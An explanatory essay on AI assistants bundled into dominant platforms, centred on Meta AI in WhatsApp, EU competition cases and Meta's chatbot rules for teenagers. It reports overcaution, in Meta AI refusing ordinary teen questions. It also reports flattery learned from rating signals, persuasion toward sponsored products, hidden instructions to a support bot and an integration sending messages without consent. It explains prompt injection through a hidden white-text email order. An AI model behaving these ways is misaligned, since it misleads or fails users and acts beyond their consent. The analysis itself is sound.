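# AI assistants built into dominant platforms: exposure, exit and incentives for safety

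## What it means to build an assistant into a platform people cannot easily leave

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Some people chose and installed their first one, while others found it in an app they already had. In spring 2025, Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to its messaging app WhatsApp in Europe, in a rollout that covered 41 countries according to Computing's *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe*. Users saw a new blue circle on the screen that lists their chats. WhatsApp called it "entirely optional", but users could not remove it, as the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* reported. That June, Barry Smethurst, a WhatsApp user in Britain, asked the assistant for a train company's phone number and got a private individual's number instead. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp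 Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, describes the case.

Bundling means supplying an assistant as part of a product people already use for another reason, so that they get it without choosing it. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) objected to this in July 2025, when it opened a case against Meta for combining its assistant with WhatsApp and building it into the search bar without any request from users. Competition lawyers call this tying, as does Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority opened an investigation into Meta's decision*. The authority treats messaging and AI assistants as separate markets, and it suspects Meta of using its strength in messaging to strengthen its position in assistants.

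The default assistant is the one that opens unless the user changes a setting. A phone can come with two assistants, but only one opens when the user holds down the home button. Companies pay heavily to be the default. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a US court's 2024 finding that Google had paid Apple roughly 36% of search revenue to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. A company would be unlikely to pay that much if most people were ready to change the setting. Economists have since run experiments on how likely people are to keep defaults.

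How much bundling matters depends on how hard the product is to leave. A near-monopoly platform is one so widely used in its market that leaving it means losing contacts, services or a device's functions. That term is descriptive, whereas a dominant position is a legal finding under EU competition law that a company can act largely independently of its rivals and customers. Only abusing such a position is unlawful. The Italian authority considers Meta dominant in consumer messaging apps. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds a separate category, the gatekeeper, which is a company that the European Commission names as controlling a main route between businesses and users.

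Network effects and switching costs keep people on these platforms. A network effect makes a service more useful to each person as more people join. A parent who dislikes the blue circle can easily install another messenger, but the school's parents' group will still be on WhatsApp, and moving it means persuading every member to switch at about the same time. Switching costs are what one person loses by moving alone, such as paid-for apps, years of photos and messages, or the habit of knowing where everything is. They matter most on phones. People generally carry only one, which economists call single-homing, and Scott Morton points out that an assistant can reach them only if it is available on that phone. WeChat in China is a super app, which combines messaging, payment and many outside services, so anyone who leaves it to avoid its assistant, Xiaowei, also gives up a way to pay. The assistant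 can add to switching costs too. The Italian authority warned that users could end up "locked in" to Meta AI, because its answers seem to grow more useful as it draws on what they have told it.

### Degrees of integration

Assistants sit at different depths in a product, and the depth largely determines what a fault can do.

An assistant is least integrated into a platform when it is a separate app that the user chooses to install and can delete. Its faults affect people who wanted an assistant, through what they read, such as a wrong dose, bad legal advice or encouragement at a bad moment. The harm can be serious, but in most cases the user has to believe the answer and act on it first.

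Preinstalling an assistant app on a phone changes who receives its answers, but not how good they are. Buyers find the assistant already on the phone, and many of them have never compared assistants and don't know what this one gets wrong.

When an assistant is a button inside another app, people come across it while doing something else. In WhatsApp, it shares the search bar with the user's contacts and chats. Smethurst's wrong number was an ordinary chatbot error, but it appeared in an app where people expect phone numbers to be right. Users cannot delete the assistant without deleting WhatsApp. They may still see it even if they avoid the button. Deeplinks' *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) explains that any member of a group chat can call it in by typing "@Meta AI".

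An assistant that reads the user's messages, files or screen can mishandle material the user never typed into it. It may misreport what a doctor's email said, or put a confidential remark into a summary meant for somebody else. It also reads text written by strangers, who can try to give it instructions that way. People do not always know whether an assistant has this access. In 2025 a viral post claimed that Meta's AI could read private WhatsApp chats unless users switched on a privacy setting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, corrected the claim on its Deeplinks blog, explaining that Meta AI did not read private conversations unless someone in the chat invoked it.

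An assistant is most deeply built into a platform when it can act in other apps. Users may notice a faulty answer before they rely on it, but a faulty action has already happened by the time they notice it. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), another machine-written entry, reports that in August 2026 a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT integration for the Mac let the assistant send text messages through Apple's iMessage without the user's approval. The integration could also read messages, so the assistant could both see private conversations and, because of the flaw, reply to them in the user's name without approval.

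An assistant needs the operating system's cooperation to read and act across a whole device. According to Scott Morton, it needs a way for the user to call it up, data about what the user is doing, the ability to act in apps, and computing resources on the device. An operating-system assistant has this access, so it can read the screen, use device data and act in other apps. It usually belongs to the system's owner, but ChatGPT on the Mac was an outside company's product. Regulators in Europe want more outside companies to have deep access through interoperability, which lets rival assistants use the same platform functions as the owner's assistant. Depth of access is therefore separate from bundling. Depth determines how much damage one fault can do to one person, whoever made the assistant, while bundling adds users who never chose it.

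### Alignment and four ways it fails

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as it should, towards its users and by the values its makers have set for it. This is difficult because nobody writes the behaviour down line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model learns the behaviour that the signals rewarded, which can differ from what the developers intended. Owners also give a finished model written instructions, which users normally do not see.

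An alignment fault is behaviour that departs from users' interests or from the values the assistant should follow. By this definition, an assistant can carry out its owner's instructions perfectly and still be at fault towards the person using it. The causes fall into four groups, which call for different remedies.

Training errors can make an assistant behave in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the test results looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI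 released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

That episode was an extreme case of a common problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the users described deception or illegal conduct. One part of the test, described in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again, which is evidence against the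 idea that users will punish a faulty assistant.

A company has a conflict of interest when it builds an assistant to protect itself at the user's expense. In October 2026 Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found hidden instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) quotes one instruction, that the AI should not recommend contacting any data protection authority when people could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe informs users that they have a right to complain to such an authority. WhatsApp replied that the notes were for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it did not want the chatbot to give legal advice. That is a reasonable ground for keeping a chatbot out of lawsuits, but a weak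 reason not to mention a regulator. The instructions are evidence of what WhatsApp wanted, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that it is unknown whether the chatbot ever followed them, because Redact did not read its answers.

Deliberate steering goes beyond self-protection, because the owner uses the assistant to move people towards a purchase, a party or an opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot showed those books first without trying to persuade, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, and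 fewer than one in four of those participants reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The stakes were low, since participants were only choosing a book, but the effect held across all five models tested, which were leading commercial ones.

Companies have been more careful than this, at least according to their own documentation. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 survey of that documentation, found mostly clearly labelled advertising units as of May 2026, such as those below ChatGPT's answers to some users, and no advertising in Anthropic's Claude. Users who suspect steering can also add a short prompt to their request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested several, and the best cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source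 models. But most people in the book experiment suspected nothing and would have had no reason to try one. An owner could use the same methods for political steering, by instructing an assistant to prefer one party's account of events or to leave a subject out.

The last kind of fault, prompt injection, comes from outsiders who hide text in a message, page or file that an assistant obeys as if its user had written it. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the material it is reading as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one message contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. An assistant that can only read might garble the summary, but one that can also act might send the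 statement. Machines can easily pick up text that people cannot see. Redact counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of WhatsApp's help pages, though most were harmless.

An owner's incentives to fix these faults differ. Prompt injection harms users and damages the owner's reputation, so both want it fixed. Flattery is harder to fix, because flattering answers may get higher ratings, even though ratings are supposed to help detect the problem. An owner who profits from sponsored recommendations, or from users not knowing about the regulator, can leave those faults in place however many safety staff it employs.

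### Exposure, exit and safety investment

Three questions apply to every bundled assistant. The first is the extent of exposure, meaning how many people its faults reach, how often, and with what access to their data and accounts. The second is how easily users can exit by switching the assistant off, using another one, or leaving the platform. Those who stay still have voice, which means they can try to change the product through complaints, protest, press coverage and legal action. The third is whether bundling gives the owner more or less reason for safety investment, which is the money, staff, testing and delay it accepts to reduce alignment faults.

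Much of the evidence comes from competition cases, which are meant to protect market access rather than safety. When the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its case against Meta that November, it said it was concerned that Meta might limit "production, market access or technical developments" in chatbot services. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp because it saw a risk of irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Scott Morton's argument for opening Android to rivals is also about preventing a monopoly and encouraging innovation. An authority can prove that a company shut out its competitors without learning whether the company's assistant flatters people or leaks their messages.

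The link to safety therefore has to be argued. One argument is that rivals give dissatisfied users somewhere to go, losing users costs the owner money, and so the owner will spend on safety to keep them. This works only if users notice the fault, and most of the people steered by Salvi and colleagues' chatbot did not. Users must also mind the fault, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering model. Opening a platform also gives more companies the power to read and act on people's devices, although Scott Morton notes that the Commission's draft rules for Android would let Google admit only providers that behave responsibly. The opposing argument is that a company sure of keeping its users can test longer and release later than one racing its rivals. There are economic models supporting each side. Competition files are most useful on the first two questions,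 since they record where a company placed its assistant, what access it kept for itself and whether users could refuse. They contain much less about what the company spent to make the assistant safe.

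## Meta AI in WhatsApp

WhatsApp users can reach Meta AI through the blue circle, the search bar or a group chat. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU have taken action against Meta since the assistant arrived. They have focused mostly on whether other companies' assistants may operate in WhatsApp, and much less on whether users can remove Meta's.

### The assistant and its settings

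WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users worldwide, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a higher figure of more than 3 billion a month in spring 2025, and said that May that about a billion people a month were using Meta AI. The Meta AI figure is a poor guide to how many people rely on the assistant in WhatsApp, because it includes people who use it in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and counts someone who opened it once the same as someone who uses it every day. The number of people who could come across it in WhatsApp is easier to establish. In Brazil, WhatsApp reaches more than 150 million people, and 99% of smartphone owners have installed it. In Italy it has 37 million users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*.

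People who do not want the assistant can delete their chats with it but cannot remove the Meta AI circle. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation examined in 2025, stops members of a chat from bringing Meta AI into it, but someone has to turn the setting on separately in each chat.

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption limits what the assistant can read. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it, so WhatsApp cannot read the private messages it carries. But Meta AI runs on Meta's servers, so Meta receives and can read any question sent to the assistant, including a group chat message that calls on it. Encryption still keeps outsiders from reading these messages on their way to Meta.

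In May 2026 Meta added an option called Incognito Chat. According to PPC Land, it uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a server that the server's operator cannot inspect, to prevent even Meta from reading the conversation. This is useful to people who don't want to share medical or financial problems with an advertising company. It also makes the assistant's faults harder to find, because Meta cannot review these conversations for dangerous answers.

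In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they saw on its platforms. Someone who had asked about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. The change initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Meta also said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising, and that it would use WhatsApp conversations only if the user had linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. Users could opt out only by not talking to the assistant. Meta can profit from these conversations without steering them, because users' questions are useful to advertisers even when the answers are impartial. But the policy also gives Meta a reason to want longer and more personal conversations, which flattering answers can encourage.

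### How rivals got in and were shut out

On 30 July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority opened case A576 against the bundling of Meta AI with WhatsApp. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog, calls the bundling a "fairly clear cut" abuse. Rival assistants were also available in WhatsApp at that point, but they were less visible.

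AI companies offered their chatbots in WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, the interface that connects companies' own systems to WhatsApp. When a passenger messages an airline, for example, WhatsApp passes the message to the airline's computers, and their reply appears in the chat. An AI company can connect a chatbot in the same way. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) takes the history from the European Commission's full decision. Meta opened the interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The Spanish assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026).

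On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms. Companies could still use AI to support another service, as the airline does, but they could no longer offer a general-purpose assistant as the main product. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing providers from 15 January 2026. OpenAI told people who used ChatGPT in WhatsApp to download its app, create an account and link it to their WhatsApp number before the deadline if they wanted to keep their history. Their conversations would not transfer automatically afterwards, and WhatsApp did not support exporting them. These steps are not difficult, but many of these people had been using ChatGPT without an account, inside an app they already had open, and Meta AI was the only assistant they could still use that way.

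The Italian authority reacted first. On 25 November it added the new terms to its case and started proceedings for interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until an investigation ends. It gave three reasons for urgency: the current opportunity to train AI models would not come again, use of assistants was growing exponentially, and Meta alone had access to an enormous group of users. According to Wolters Kluwer, the proposed measures would have suspended the ban and stopped Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that made Meta AI more prominent at its competitors' expense. The authority imposed measures on 24 December. *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Meta complied by letting rivals back in for a fee.

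In Brazil, the competition authority CADE also found signs that WhatsApp was dominant, and ordered interim measures on 12 January 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright reported on 10 February that a federal court had suspended them shortly afterwards at Meta's request. Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Kirkwood wrote the same day that Brazil had secured an exemption and that people there could still use other chatbots. PPC Land's timeline, published in June, dates the measures to 25 January, gives a daily fine of 250,000 reais, and does not mention the court. ChatGPT had still not returned to WhatsApp in Brazil by July, when OpenAI restored it only in Europe.

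The European Commission opened its own case, AT.41034, on 4 December 2025. It covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) but at first left out Italy, where the national authority was already acting. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case for the company to answer. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later lifted the ban, offering access for a fee as it had in Italy. In a second set of objections on 15 April, the Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban and added Italy to its case. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

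On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover and daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that it would end by June 2029 at the latest.

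### The legal test

To impose interim measures, the Commission has to find that a company has broken competition law "at first sight", which is a lower standard than a final decision requires. It must also find an urgent need for protection, because waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Kirkwood lists a further requirement, that the measures be proportionate once everyone's interests have been weighed. Lawyers and officials regard the test as hard to meet. The Commission has used its present powers, which date from 2004, only once before, as the law firm Hausfeld notes. That was in 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. (The Commission's press release on Meta misprints the year as 2009.)

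The usual alternative, an antitrust investigation by the Commission, takes almost four years on average, according to a study that Kirkwood cites. The case over Google's shopping search began in 2010, produced a decision in 2017 and ended in court in 2024. An assistant that lost its main route to users at the start of such a case would probably shut down before a favorable ruling could help it.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission has provisionally found that Meta has been dominant since at least January 2023, based on WhatsApp's large user base in Europe and its network effects. These also make WhatsApp an important way for other digital services to reach people, and the rest of the case depends on this.

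The alleged abuse is a refusal to supply, in which a dominant company denies others something they need to compete. EU law limits such claims, since a company that builds something can normally decide who uses it. If the company has never shared what it built, a rival generally has to show that access is indispensable. The Commission argues that WhatsApp's business interface is different because Meta developed it for other companies and had already given the assistants access. Steptoe agrees that an authority can establish an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start.

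The case is urgent because AI assistants are still gaining their first regular users, whose data can improve the product and attract more users. Ribera warned that the market might "tip", meaning that one company would get too far ahead for the others to catch up. A final decision against Meta after that point could punish the company but might not restore competition. This is a prediction about a market that changes every few months. The Commission did not need to prove that it would come true, only that there was a serious risk of harm that could not be undone later.

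Lawyers have doubts about the refusal to supply in particular. Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether assistants cannot do without the interface or merely find it attractive, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that the EU's top court has largely settled this in the Commission's favour. The court's 2025 judgment concerned Google's refusal to admit an electric-car charging app to Android Auto, a system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that excluding an app from a platform built for other companies to use can be an abuse even when the app could survive without it, if the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers.

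That would make the Commission's task much easier if Meta built the interface for companies like OpenAI. Meta can answer that it built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, and that AI companies found another use for it. The Commission can reply that the old terms didn't limit the interface to that purpose, and that Meta tolerated the assistants for two and a half years, from Luzia's arrival to the change of terms. The judgment makes the Commission's position reasonable, but it concerned one app that complemented Android Auto, whereas ChatGPT competes directly with Meta AI. Schrepel calls the Commission's test new.

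### Meta's objections

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need access to WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta has publicly complained about having to provide a paid product for free.

The technical argument has some basis, since a chatbot with millions of users generates a great deal of traffic and Meta had not planned the interface around it. But Meta had carried that traffic until January 2026, and Ribera pointed out that the order only required it to resume what it had been doing. Meta's offer of paid access weakens the argument further. If its systems could handle the assistants once they paid, the problem was the cost of the traffic, which would justify charging for it rather than banning it.

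Meta's complaint about the price is stronger. It told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta called this overreach and said the many European companies that do pay would subsidise it. The Commission answers that it restored Meta's own terms. From November 2024 until the ban, Meta did not charge for replies to users' questions, which counted as service messages. The free terms were therefore less than a year old when Meta withdrew them, a short time on which to base an obligation that could last until 2029.

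Even so, Meta banned the assistants first, rather than simply charging for service messages, and proposed a fee after the authorities had stepped in. The Commission did not accept that paying this fee gave rivals meaningful access, and Ribera said it was too high for any competitor to sustain. Schrepel notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful, and that no earlier Commission order against an abuse of dominance had set a price of zero. A small company that builds its business on free access to WhatsApp therefore cannot know what it will pay when the order ends.

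Meta also denied that assistants need WhatsApp. It said in February that the Commission "incorrectly assumes" the interface is a key distribution channel for chatbots. This has some support from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, which reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months ending on 30 September 2026. ChatGPT was missing from WhatsApp for more than half of that period, so it clearly has other ways to reach people.

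The smaller companies that complained to the Commission included the developer of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to GDN Online. Few people will search an app store for an assistant they have never heard of, though they might try one that a friend forwards as a WhatsApp contact. The harm that the Commission wants to prevent is therefore more plausible for these companies than for OpenAI, which also benefits from the order but probably needed it least. The Commission's case would be more convincing with public figures on how many users these smaller companies lost between January and June.

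### Compliance and the appeal

Meta had until about 16 June to comply. Steptoe wrote after that date that nobody had publicly confirmed whether access was back. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, about a month after the deadline. Meta may have caused the delay, or OpenAI may have needed time to reconnect its service. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that ChatGPT could handle text, images and voice messages and did not require an account. It is available only in the EEA, and OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* help page explains that availability depends on the country code of the user's WhatsApp number, so a student who lives in Paris but has a British number cannot use it.

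Meta appealed the interim order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of the Commission's use of a rare power. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so Meta has to keep the interface open unless a court decides otherwise.

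In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales, and the court suspended them within a few months. According to Steptoe, the court found the Commission's legal assessment open to serious doubt and the harm not irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the measures. Meta can attack the Commission's order on similar grounds by arguing that the market for assistants is not about to tip. But Meta had already opened its interface to the assistants, whereas IMS Health had never shared the data structure its rivals wanted.

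### What the order does not change

The order concerns rivals' access to the interface. As PPC Land points out, it does not govern Meta's own product, so Meta AI keeps its circle and its place in the search bar. A rival assistant appears in the contact list only after the user has found its number and written to it. It receives what people send it there but cannot answer from the search bar. Only Meta AI is therefore shown to people who have not looked for an assistant.

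The Digital Markets Act has not filled this gap, even though Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. The Act imposes a fixed list of obligations, and in Steptoe's view none of them fits this case. Its rule on opening up messaging apps lets users of rival messaging services write to WhatsApp users, but does not cover AI assistants. The Commission used the Act a month later to require equal access for rival assistants on Google's Android phones, where the obligations fit better.

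Only the Italian case, in its original form, concerns whether Meta may put the assistant in WhatsApp without users asking for it. The interim measures that the authority proposed in November 2025 would have stopped Meta from making the assistant more prominent, but would not have let users remove it. Neither Italy's measures nor the Commission's address the quality of the assistant's answers, the use of conversations for advertising, or the way the assistant talks to children. People who live in Europe and have a European number can again use ChatGPT or Luzia in WhatsApp. As in spring 2025, people who want no assistant in WhatsApp can ignore the Meta AI button but cannot remove it.

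## Meta's rules for chatbot conversations with children

Teenagers are among the people who cannot remove Meta AI. Meta offers the assistant to anyone aged 13 or over in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, along with AI characters, which are chatbots with a name and a personality. Meta created some of the characters, gave some the voices of celebrities, and lets users make others. It also writes the rules for what the assistant and the characters may say to children. In August 2025, Reuters published an investigation into those rules.

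### The content standards

Reuters had seen an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Such rules directly affect how the chatbots behave, because training is unlikely to discourage an answer that reviewers have been told to accept.

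According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, Meta's standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. One example involved an eight-year-old. The standards did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They let Meta AI write an argument demeaning a racial group, or a false story about a public figure if it added that the story was untrue, but barred it from giving definitive medical, legal or financial recommendations. The standards set only a minimum, since the document described acceptable answers as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

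According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had not enforced those policies consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the new version, so outsiders could not check the revised rules.

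The document was long, and the people who approved it may not have read every example, so a mistake is possible. But Senator Edward Markey pointed out that it repeatedly included hypothetical conversations between Meta's chatbots and children, even though Meta supposedly keeps children off its platforms.

### What staff warned and what executives decided

Meta's explanation became harder to accept in January 2026, when internal emails and messages appeared in a New Mexico court. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them through his lawsuit against Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), another Reuters report, describes them.

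In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. A message from February relayed Mark Zuckerberg's view that adults should not have such characters and that at least younger teenagers should not have sexually explicit conversations. But a summary of a 20 February meeting recorded that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. According to the same exchange, staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

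Torrez argued that Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff. Meta accused him of "cherry-picking", and Stone said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits for younger users. Stone is right about that, and Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage characters. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so the evidence of his views is second-hand. Still, if the March messages are accurate, people at Meta were working on romantic chatbots for teenagers. An error more plausibly explains the example about an eight-year-old than the permission to flirt with teenagers.

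Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a public backlash.

### Tests with teenage accounts

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published test conversations in which Meta's AI engaged in sexual role-play with a user who claimed to be 14, as Jim Steyer (2025) recounts. Steyer runs Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

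His organisation later tested Meta AI on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and its stand-alone app, using accounts registered with teenage ages. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its testers imitate how young people use a product, in both single questions and longer exchanges. Robbie Torney (2025) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that the group had worked on its chatbot tests with a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school.

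Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* rated both the assistant and the characters an unacceptable risk for teenagers. In some conversations, testers disclosed self-harm and received no crisis information. In others, the AI helped with dangerous dieting, or a character claimed to be a real person who had seen the tester at school. The AI also refused to answer some ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. Its memory feature retained a tester's weight goals across conversations, and the AI repeatedly brought them up, but the feature did not retain her remarks about loving her sister and liking history. Meta had greatly improved its filters for sexual content since the earlier reports, although they still missed some role-play.

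The assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so it is good evidence that these faults existed but not of how common they were. Damon McCoy, a professor who was an expert witness in the New Mexico case, cited internal Meta tests in which the company's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is the worst result, not an average, and companies tend to write test prompts to provoke failures, so it does not mean that two-thirds of teenagers' conversations went wrong.

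*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) relays a WIRED report that Meta also tested its competitors' chatbots, with contractors using fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. Meta described this as safety work. Meta could therefore pay for testing on a large scale, but testing would not have prevented a lapse that came from a decision to allow the behaviour.

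### What parents and teenagers can switch off

When Common Sense Media assessed Meta AI, parents could neither monitor nor block their children's conversations with it. On 17 October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*), but they would not be able to turn off the assistant (Fortune, 2025).

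In an update to the same post on 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version, though they could still use its assistant. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology identified as likely teenagers.

Meta's later controls let parents supervise the assistant without removing it. Since April 2026, parents in several countries have been able to see which topics their child raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, as Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes. The list has at most ten topics, and parents cannot see the questions or answers, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A parent might learn that a child had asked about mental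 health, but not that the assistant had given bad advice. Withholding the conversations protects the child's privacy, but parents are unlikely to discover the assistant's faults from a list of topics.

In July Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teen's conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. An AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) also reports that more than 75 clinicians reviewed the assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts. Meta is using their comments to stop the assistant from ending sensitive conversations too abruptly, a problem similar to the refusals that Common Sense Media had found. Parents can also choose a stricter setting, called Limited Content, in which the assistant declines more requests. Meta extended supervision to the stand-alone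 Meta AI app on 5 October, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

These tools help only families that have set up supervision. Meta reported in April that the number of supervised American teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but did not say how many there were. Many parents may not know that they need the tools. Torney testified that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, and that only 37% of their parents knew. Meta's April announcement listed Facebook, Messenger and Instagram as the apps where parents could see topics, but did not list WhatsApp.

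None of these controls removes the assistant. Parents can limit Instagram to 15 minutes a day, but that also limits the time their child can spend talking to friends there. Common Sense Media petitioned Meta to remove Meta AI from all accounts for under-18s or, failing that, to let both teenagers and parents turn it off. Meta staff had asked for much the same parental control in 2024.

### Character.AI and the role of bundling

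Bundling is an obvious possible explanation for Meta's rules. Meta listed its chatbot characters beside friends in teenagers' messages, and had little reason to fear that a bad chatbot would make teenagers leave Instagram.

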